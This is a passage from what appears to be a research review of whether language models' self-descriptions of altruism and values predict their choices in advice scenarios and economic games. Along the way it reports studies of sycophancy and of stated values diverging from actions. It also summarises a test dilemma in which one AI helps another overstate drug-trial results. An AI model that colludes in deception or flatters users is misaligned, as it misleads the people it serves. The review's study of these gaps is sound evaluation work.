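Another problem with the two scales is that careless answering can produce a gap between them. A model that rated every statement 7 would get full marks on the 12 ordinary statements and the minimum on the three reversed ones, for an average of 5.8, or 80% after rescaling. If it also answered "A" to every scenario, its choice score would be near 50% because the options are in random order. It would then have a Calibration Gap of about 30 points without having responded to the content of any question. Mistral NeMo's scores are close to this (78.5%, 47.9% and 30.6), but one would need its ratings of the individual statements to tell whether it answered this way. Blanket agreement can't fully explain the gap across the group, because 13 models scored above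 80%, which requires rating at least some of the reversed statements below 7. Andric lists a habit of agreeing as one possible cause of the gap, along with training that rewards models for expressing good values but not for acting on them.

Andric responds to worries about what the scores mean by saying that the main contribution is comparative and does not depend on having measured "true" altruism. This is a fair defense of some of the results. Grok 4 Fast rated itself 8.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did and chose the altruistic option 29.2 points less often. That contrast holds under any conversion of the ratings that preserves their order. But the claim that 75% of models are overconfident depends on which conversion is used.

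### Advice to a friend

The questionnaire and the scenarios also cover somewhat different things, which should weaken the relationship between them, according to the matching principle from the human studies. One questionnaire statement is that the model often suggests donating some of a user's spare money to charity. In the closest scenario, the friend must either donate all of $100 or keep it. A model could agree with the statement, act on it in every conversation, and still advise the friend to keep the money, because donating $20 isn't an option. In another scenario, a stranger is drowning, and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Lifesaving advice for untrained bystanders is generally not to swim out, so a model that picks the safer option may be giving good advice and still score as selfish.

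Andric framed the scenarios as advice because models tend to hedge when asked about themselves, and acknowledges that this changes what the test measures. The model gives up nothing, even hypothetically, so the 65.6% does not measure cooperative disposition as defined here.

The advice framing is a bigger problem for calling the behavior "altruism" than for comparing the questionnaire with the forced choices, because many of the 15 statements are also about advice. They describe what the model encourages users to do, what it suggests in their conflicts with neighbors, and when it recommends that they give something up. A scenario about advising a friend matches those statements more closely than a dictator game would. So the results show roughly that these models describe themselves as more consistently in favor of generosity than their advice is when they have only two extreme options. This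 is worth knowing about a product that gives advice, but it falls short of showing that models "virtue signal", as Andric puts it.

### What 24 models can show about rank

On rank agreement, the study found a correlation of 0.36 between self-report and altruistic choices (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66). The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes values that would be high in a study of people. The estimate is close to the average of 0.38 that Kraus found between people's attitudes and behavior, and well above the 0.14 that Thielmann and colleagues report between altruism scores and giving in the dictator game.

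A sample of 24 models is too small to establish whether the two measures are correlated. If the true correlation were 0.36, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten, and detecting it four times in five would take nearly 60 models. Removing a single model can also change the result substantially. The correlation in the published scores is 0.24 without gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that scored low on both measures, and 0.44 without Grok 4 Fast, which would have been statistically significant. The models are also not independent cases, since seven come from OpenAI and several others share a model family.

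The word task from the same project shows how small samples can mislead. In a pilot with eight models, its scores had a correlation of −0.63 with altruistic choices, which suggested that models with stronger associations chose altruistically less often. With all 24 models, the correlation was 0.22. Neither correlation was significant. Many of the scores were so close to the maximum that they could have predicted little about the models' choices.

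Andric notes in the results that the study lacked the power to detect correlations below about 0.50 and cannot show that self-report and choice are unrelated. In the conclusion, however, Andric writes that models' statements do not predict their actions. The results section is right, because the study found a moderate positive relationship that might be due to chance.

### More specific questions

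Andric recommends that future evaluations ask models to predict their own behavior in the domain being tested, which the 15 statements mostly do not do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that this would help. The study gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits that includes agreeableness. The other followed Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, which asks about intentions and attitudes toward one particular act. A Big Five statement might be about being cautious in general, while the Planned Behavior statement was about intending to flip cards carefully in a card game.

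The researchers compared each model's behavior across 54 conditions, which differed in features such as the randomness setting and the wording of the instructions. They checked whether, for example, a model behaved more cautiously in the conditions where it had said it would. Answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on three tasks.

| Task | Correlation with specific questions |
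|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 |
| Giving in to others' wrong opinions | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 |

The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07. On a fourth task, about stereotypes, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it (−0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues had expected something like this, because the same reversal sometimes occurs in people who try hard to suppress a bias. Including this task lowers the overall average to 0.25. Results for individual models ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

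In all of these runs, the model's questionnaire answers were still in the conversation when it did the task, so it may only have been staying consistent with text it could see. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior largely disappeared for giving in to others' opinions but remained for honesty. Andric ran the questionnaire and the scenarios as separate experiments, which is a harder and more realistic test. None of the four tasks involved sharing anything, so it is only a reasonable guess that a well-matched questionnaire would predict generosity.

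*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) is closer to Andric's design because its choices are also responses to people seeking advice. It tests whether a model's advice favors the same values that the model ranks highly on a questionnaire, using ten general values that range from power to benevolence. The correlation across the ten values was about 0.3 for models and about 0.4 for people who answered the same questionnaire and more than 100 of the scenarios, so the models were only slightly less consistent. Since benevolence is just one of the ten values, a model could do well on this measure and still be wrong about its own generosity.

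### Models with assigned values

The remaining studies prompt models to hold particular values before testing them. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven models prompts such as "imagine being a person who greatly values power". Each model then completed a questionnaire about its values and another about helping and sharing, and played a charity game in which contributing to others conflicted with its own gain. This is one of the few studies to give the same models both a prosociality questionnaire and a sharing choice, though it relates the results of each to ten values rather than to each other.

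Yehudai and colleagues calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behavior among the simulated people, and compared the results with those from human studies. The two sets of correlations were fairly similar, with an average correlation of 0.59 between them across models and behaviors. So if benevolent people tend to give more than power-seeking people do, the simulated ones tend to as well. The figure does not show that the relationships are equally strong, since it would be a perfect 1 if every correlation among the simulated people were twice as large as in real people.

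Strong relationships between questionnaire answers and choices would not be surprising here, because the same prompt shapes both. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, also assigned personalities before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) reports that agreeableness led to cooperation more than any other trait did in all three OpenAI models tested. A model told to be agreeable can play agreeably by following the instruction, even if its description of itself without that instruction is inaccurate.

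## How the form of the question changes the measured gap

Andric's scenarios offered no balanced option, so the Calibration Gap partly reflects which answers were allowed. Other researchers have deliberately varied the allowed answers and found that this can turn a weak match between a model's statements and its choices into a strong one. Most of their studies concern values in general, such as privacy and truthfulness, and include cooperation as only one of many values, if at all.

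### Two rankings of the same values

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method the main study builds on. They condensed the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models into 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and cooperation, and ranked those values in two ways.

The stated ranking comes from abstract questions such as "Which is more important to uphold: privacy or care?" The questions pair each of the 16 values with every other value, in both orders and in five wordings, which makes 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions.

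The revealed ranking comes from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 short stories that each end in a choice between two actions. In one, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI is overstating how well an experimental drug works. Telling the truth counts toward truthfulness, while helping the other AI lie counts toward collaborating with it and protecting the sick children who would otherwise die. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the stories and labeled each action with the values behind it, and human annotators who checked 150 of them mostly agreed with the labels.

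When a model picks an action, every value behind it wins and every value behind the other action loses. Some values face tougher opponents than others, so Chiu and colleagues convert the results into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. In the usual chess version, the expected result depends on the difference in ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

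A value rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of the time, so a win raises its rating only a little, while a loss lowers it a lot. The final ratings rank the values from 1 to 16.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how well the two orders match. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, then, without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1))

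GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th when asked and 1st in the dilemmas. That 13-place difference alone lowers the rank correlation (ρ) between the two rankings by 0.25. Chiu and colleagues found correlations of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and concluded that asking models about their values doesn't effectively predict their choices in risky situations. The minus signs mean little, however, because with 16 values a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant.

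This correlation also differs from rank agreement between models because it measures whether one model ranks its own values in the same order twice. A model could score highly and still rank cooperation differently the second time, and the score wouldn't show whether models that claim to be more cooperative actually cooperate more.

### Letting models decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 24 models and varied the permitted answers. In the forced version, a model had to pick one of two options, while in the open version it could also answer that the two were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. Both rankings excluded these neutral answers. The study ranked stated values by the share of the remaining comparisons each one won, and used Elo ratings only for the dilemmas.

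| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row occurs because allowing neutral answers removes many near-arbitrary picks. Under forced choice, a model with no firm view on whether adaptability matters more than learning still has to name one. Its answer may depend on the wording or on which value came first, but it counts as much as a firm judgment. When neutral answers are allowed, the ranking rests mostly on comparisons where the model has a definite preference, and those preferences better match its choices in the dilemmas.

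Excluding neutral answers discards a lot of data. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions, to which models gave neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A neutral share of 48.2% leaves about 78 usable answers per value, but a share of 95% would leave only seven or eight. With so few, a value that won all three of its decisive comparisons would outrank one that won six out of seven.

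In the third row, the same filter removes evidence about what the models choose. Versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave neutral answers in nearly all of the dilemmas, which left too few wins and losses to rank 16 values. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly kept choosing. A correlation near zero in this condition is poor evidence that models act against what they say, because many of them have hardly any revealed ranking to compare with the stated one. Mahajan and colleagues recommend treating neutral answers as a result in their own right.

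A neutral answer is harder to interpret. The model might be indifferent, it might reasonably need more details, or it might have learned to avoid taking sides. One of the published Anthropic principles that Chiu and colleagues drew on favors the response least likely to imply that the model has preferences or opinions. A model trained on that principle could answer "it depends" and still choose quite predictably when it has to.

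Some evidence supports this last possibility. Chiu and colleagues measured how consistent each forced ranking was, using an index on which 1 means perfect agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 across different kinds of dilemma but only 0.550 across different wordings of the abstract questions. GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. Forced choices in the dilemmas were not random, so discarding dilemmas that a model answers only when forced may lose information about its behavior.

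Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling it to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. Many others, including the Claude models as a group, matched their stated rankings less well than before. In earlier work by Andy Liu and colleagues, similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six, so a list of 16 may be too long for models to apply.

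The scoring may understate how closely the models followed the list. They were told to compare only the top value on each side, but the Elo ratings credit every value behind the chosen action. A low-ranked value that often appears alongside truthfulness would be credited with wins even if the model followed the list exactly. However, the dilemmas without the list were scored the same way, so this doesn't easily explain why the match got worse.

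### Principles and particular cases

Ranking questions have an advantage over rating scales when social desirability bias is a concern. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models show a human-like form of this bias in personality surveys, and Kocielnik and colleagues list it among several distortions in models' self-reports. A model can give itself top marks for every virtue on a rating scale, but when it must choose between care and truthfulness, neither answer is obviously more flattering.

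Yes-or-no questions about principles are more exposed. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 of them and paired each with several concrete cases. One asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The matching cases ask the model to complete a sentence about a nurse or an engineer with "she" or "he". The question has an obvious respectable answer, while the sentences don't announce what they are testing. (Repeating the question about AI systems in general would not help here, because it is already general.)

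Gu and colleagues put each principle to the model in ten paraphrases and measured how much its support changed in the concrete cases:

deviation = |share of choices following the principle in the cases − share of answers endorsing it in general|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. These are large shifts, but in some pairs the two questions aren't equivalent. One general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of its cases, a self-driving car must hit either five pedestrians or two other people, and the model must say what the car should do. Someone can consistently find the first sacrifice acceptable without thinking that the car is obliged to make the second. In another pair, the general question is whether people put looks above money when choosing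 a partner, but the model then has to choose a partner as a character called Peter, whose preferences may differ from most people's.

### When stated preferences do predict behavior

Preferences predicted behavior much better in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of five frontier models from two unnamed companies. The researchers first asked each model which of two possible donation recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs among 72 recipients. They also asked it to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

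In separate queries, a user then asked for help deciding where to donate. Models overwhelmingly recommended the recipients they had said they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When models divided an imaginary $100,000 among the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less.

The difference from the value rankings is what Ajzen and Fishbein's matching principle would predict. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" concern the same pair of recipients and call for the same kind of answer, while a question about privacy and care is much further from a story about a falsified drug trial. The prompt for advice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given models permission to use their own preferences.

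Preferences had much less effect on how well models worked. The researchers told each model that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred recipients. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. Preferences had no significant effect on performance in longer tasks involving web search and computer security, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that models' persistence in at least one such task depended on who would receive the donation.

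*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models write better when their work could bring about an outcome they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, the sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low in earlier pairwise choices. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged models to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the test could detect better writing.

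A model's stated preference for a cause therefore predicts which cause it tells a user to support far better than it predicts how hard the model works for that cause. Neither result measures generosity, because the model gives up nothing and only chooses who benefits.

Asking a model about its behavior can also change how it then behaves. Kocielnik and colleagues found that when self-report and behavior were measured in separate conversations, only two of their 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significant positive link between them. On the test of giving in to others' opinions, self-reports were fairly similar whether the measurements shared a conversation or not (a correlation of 0.59), but behavior was uncorrelated between the two setups (−0.02). The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behavior it was meant to predict. Slama and colleagues avoided this problem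 by using separate queries throughout.

### Choices also depend on wording

So far this report has judged models' statements against their choices, but the choices also depend on how the prompt is presented. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. Every persona prompt described a strategic player who aimed to maximize its payoff. Only the layout varied, between plain prose, a bulleted list and a table.

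When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with plain prose. The equivalent gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Against an opponent that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with plain prose. Cooperating earns 3 points against this opponent and defecting earns 5, so this is the largest difference possible, and the model must have cooperated in practically every round with plain prose and practically none with the table.

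An effect this large can reverse the sign of a level gap. If a model predicts that it will cooperate in 50% of rounds, then cooperates in 90% with one layout and 14% with another, its prediction is 40 points too low for the first layout and 36 points too high for the second.

These players were told to maximize their payoff, so the experiment doesn't show how cooperative the models are by default. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, while reformatting the record of earlier rounds made little difference. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, found that most models favored equal splits in dictator-style games, but that hiding the social context shifted their choices.

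Even without such changes, some models choose less predictably than others. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, ranked values by how strongly models expressed them in answers to chat questions, then used the rankings to predict which of two values would prevail in new questions. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model's past choices barely predict its next one, its self-description is unlikely to predict it much better.

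Numerical answers have a similar problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's tastes and asked what that user would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the user would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, the two should be equally attractive when the first costs $50 more. But when the models were asked directly what price difference would make two options equally attractive, their answers were often far from the difference between their separate valuations. The models were judging a user's preferences rather than their own, but the result suggests caution about inferring how much a model cares about a partner from one type of question.

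### Cooperation among the other values

Chiu and colleagues define cooperation as interacting harmoniously, working together and resolving differences constructively, for mutual benefit. This definition doesn't require anyone to give anything up. In the drug-trial story, collaborating means helping another AI deceive people. A model that ranks cooperation low in these dilemmas may be refusing to collude, and it could still contribute generously in a public goods game.

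Two of the studies come closer to measuring cooperative behavior. Gu and colleagues included four sets of questions about reciprocity, on which the average deviation was 0.617 for GPT-4.1, its highest in any category, and 0.288 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On equality and fairness, the averages were 0.203 for GPT-4.1 and 0.248 for Gemini. With so few questions, GPT-4.1's high figure on reciprocity could easily be due to the particular cases, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation to be more stable than other values.

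*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten newer models' answers to a values questionnaire with their responses to 1,440 concrete conflicts. In all ten models, benevolence, meaning concern for people one is in regular contact with, was more important relative to other values in the conflicts than in the questionnaire. Universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, was less important in eight. A single score for "caring about others" would hide these opposite shifts. Giving to an anonymous partner in a dictator game is closer to universalism than to benevolence, so a model's kindness toward a colleague in a story may be a poor guide to how much it gives a stranger.

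Games also settle part of the dispute about neutral answers, because a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has to give or keep and can't answer "it depends." The closest condition in Mahajan and colleagues' study allowed neutral answers in the questions but forced a choice in the dilemmas, and it produced the best agreement. A researcher could copy it by letting models say that they don't know whether they would cooperate, and then making them play. In a dictator game, by contrast, a model with no strong preference can give 50 points out of 100. Restricting it to 0 or 100 would recreate the problem in Andric's scenarios, and the measured gap would depend on which extreme the model found less objectionable.

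## Alignment training, prosocial self-description and sharing

If Li and Shirado are right that alignment training makes models more cooperative, it should affect how much models share as well as how they describe themselves. A direct test would measure both in the same models before and after training. The studies so far have each done only part of this. One team compared self-descriptions before and after training but did not test sharing. Several others measured how much aligned models share but did not compare them with the base models.

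### Self-descriptions before and after training

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) first tested six small base models, such as Llama 3 8B, and the aligned version of each. All twelve models answered a standard Big Five personality questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. Each model answered every question 27 times, under different default prompts and randomness settings.

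The aligned models described themselves as more open to experience, less neurotic and more agreeable than the base models did. They scored about half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness, but the evidence for this increase was weaker than for the other two changes (p = 0.041, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Training also made the answers vary less from run to run for self-regulation and every Big Five trait except agreeableness (p = 0.54).

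Thielmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between agreeableness and giving in the dictator game in people. Someone half a standard deviation more agreeable than average should therefore give only about 0.08 standard deviations more. If models followed the human pattern exactly, six pairs of them would be far too few to detect the difference.

### Trait scores and behavior

Han and colleagues then gave four tasks to 12 aligned models, the six small ones and six larger ones. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. A word-association test measured social bias. An honesty test compared the model's confidence in its answers with its accuracy and with its confidence when it reviewed the same answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked for the model's view of a moral dilemma, asked again with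 a user's contrary opinion added, and recorded whether the model changed its view.

The study used human research to predict the direction of the relationship between each trait and each task. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, so agreeable models should switch more often. About 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreeableness had the highest share of the six traits, at 62%, but this was not distinguishable from chance.

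The same was true of 11 of the 12 individual models. The exception was Qwen3 235B, the largest Qwen model, at 82%. A single exception could be luck, but GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) also did better than the small Llama and Qwen models (43% to 50%), so self-reports may become more informative as models get larger.

Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods mainly shape what models say about themselves. This is only indirect evidence about cooperation, since none of the tasks involved giving anything to anyone. If trait scores had nothing to do with behavior, about 5% of the relationships should be significant by chance, compared with the 24% that were, although repeated runs of one model are not fully independent, which can raise the chance figure. The scores may therefore carry some information about behavior, though not in the pattern known from people. A relationship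 that ran in the opposite direction from the human one could still help predict what a model does, as long as it held up in new runs.

The analysis of individual models also leaves little variation for a trait score to predict. It compares repeated runs of the same model and adjusts for average differences between prompts and randomness settings, so much of the remaining variation is chance. This is like asking whether one person is more conformist on days when they score half a point higher on a questionnaire. A separate question, more useful to anyone choosing between models, is whether models that call themselves agreeable behave differently from models that don't.

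### An agreeable persona

In a further experiment, the researchers used three styles of persona prompt to tell the models to be agreeable, then repeated the questionnaire and the sycophancy task. Their regressions measure how well a score predicts whether the model had received the persona. A coefficient of β means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds that the model had received the persona by e^β.

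For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, which multiplies the odds by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and is indistinguishable from no effect. Across the three prompt styles, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so even the largest effect multiplied the odds by only about 1.4. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. The plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes the effect of personas on behavior as "much weaker" than their effect on self-description.

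This is good evidence that a prompt can greatly change a model's self-description while leaving a related behavior almost unchanged. But giving in to a user's opinion is an odd test of agreeableness. A kind and considerate character could reasonably keep its view of a moral dilemma when someone disagrees, so a model playing that character well might not switch more often than before.

### Sharing with and without reasoning

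Models behave quite differently when they have something to share. Li and Shirado's prompts gave the models no persona or goal. Models that answered without first reasoning gave away 41% to 50% of their points in the dictator game, compared with about 28% for people. Three of these four models also cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

Li and Shirado then compared each of these models with a *reasoning model* from the same developer, one designed to work through a problem at length before answering. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they instead switched on its extended thinking mode. In each cell below, the first figure is without reasoning and the second is with it.

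| | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 50% / 42% | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 47% / 30% | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 49% / 28% | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 41% / 32% | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Models gave less with reasoning than without it in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the difference varied greatly. It was tiny for Claude in the two social dilemmas. Claude was the only case where the researchers turned reasoning on and off in the same model. In the other three rows, the two models may differ in more than reasoning. Even without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away almost half its points in the dictator game.

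The GPT-4o experiments avoid the problem of comparing different models. When GPT-4o had to write out five or six steps of reasoning, its cooperation in the public goods game fell by about 60%, and further steps made little difference. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount. This second result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o's first answer was nearly always to cooperate. It may have switched to the only other option, the selfish one, because the request to respond again implied that its first answer was wrong.

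In the ten-round public goods game, all-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58% and ended below 50%. However, o1 contributed more when it played alongside GPT-4o, so it wasn't a pure free rider.

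### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, totaling 826,990 decisions. Most games ran for ten rounds, and the prompts gave the number of rounds in advance. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved far more alike in games of coordination and competition.

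A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Four of the larger Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though much of this fall may reflect size, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso attributes the differences between developers mainly to how they align their models, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause.

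Reasoning made little difference for the two models that the study tested both with and without thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time without thinking and 39.8% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. However, the non-thinking versions could also write out some reasoning before they chose, so the contrast was weaker than in Li and Shirado's experiments.

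A model's overall cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so opponents that defected more often would have lowered its overall rate. The nine frontier models played only against programmed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the other 16 models also played one another.

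The last round is more revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. People cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last, so its earlier cooperation seems to have been a way to get its opponent to cooperate. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but notes that it may simply have failed to account for the last round being different.

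A single cooperation rate is weak evidence of how a model will play, as results for Gemini 2.0 Flash show. It cooperated in 96 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's games, which used neutral letters as labels and included a record of earlier rounds, its cooperation rate never exceeded 18.5% in any round, even the first, when there was no earlier move by an opponent to respond to.

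### Models told to maximize their points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in one-shot versions of four social dilemmas. The five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

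But the prompts told every model to maximize its own points, so the defections mostly show that the models followed instructions. Even GPT-4o's cooperation may not have been generous. The models could submit probabilities instead of a single choice, and GPT-4o sometimes identified that one option was always better for it but still submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable".

Tewolde and colleagues were mainly interested in changing the rules so that cooperating would be in each player's interest. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average payoff was 0.07 in the ordinary games. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand the decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts to pay one another for particular choices. The models mostly justified their decisions by their own payoffs,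 and very few mentioned anyone else's welfare. Cooperating under a contract shows that a model understands the contract, which is useful in a negotiating agent but isn't evidence of a cooperative disposition.

### Contributions that rise where people's fall

In public goods experiments with people, contributions usually start at about half of what each person has and fall to about 15% by the tenth round. Many people contribute only as long as others do, so a few free riders gradually lower contributions across the group. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran this game with groups of four agents powered by the same open-weight model. Each agent received 20 points a round, and every point it contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four.

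Eleven models completed enough runs to compare with people. Eight matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models increased their contributions, three kept them the same and one reduced them. No model matched the human average in the dictator game. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, every model was well outside the human range.

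| | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: round 1 | Public goods: round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50% | about 50% | about 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |

The last two rows show that a model's behavior in one game is not enough to call it cooperative. Qwen3 4B always defects in the prisoner's dilemma but contributes everything to the public good, and Qwen3 32B does nearly the opposite.

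High contributions may also have little to do with generosity. Qwen3 8B cooperated in every round of both games. But Bin Tareaf also tested it on two versions of an ultimatum game, one of which paid a guaranteed 40 points for rejecting an offer. It accepted all 540 offers across the two versions, even when the offer was only 10 points. Since it took 10 points when it could have had 40, it does not seem to be using the payoffs to decide, so it is hard to describe its contributions as a sacrifice. When Bin Tareaf asked it to reason step by step, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. The reasoning may have made the payoffs affect its choice for the first time, rather than overcoming a generous impulse.

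These were small models, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may respond to payoffs more sensibly. The small models were also sensitive to trivial details. Listing the two actions in reverse order cut Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points.

### When persona prompts change play

Han and colleagues' agreeable persona barely changed sycophancy, but personas can greatly change how much models share. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) tested three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 with five kinds of persona. The altruistic ones included a "selfless philanthropist", the selfish ones included a "cunning strategist", and the control prompts were neutral or blank. With each persona, the models played a one-shot dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners.

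| Persona | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The personas made a larger difference in the dictator game, where the partner's behavior couldn't influence the choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative personas cooperated more with partners that had cooperated first. But the altruistic personas in the latest version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at least 75% of the time even with partners that always defected.

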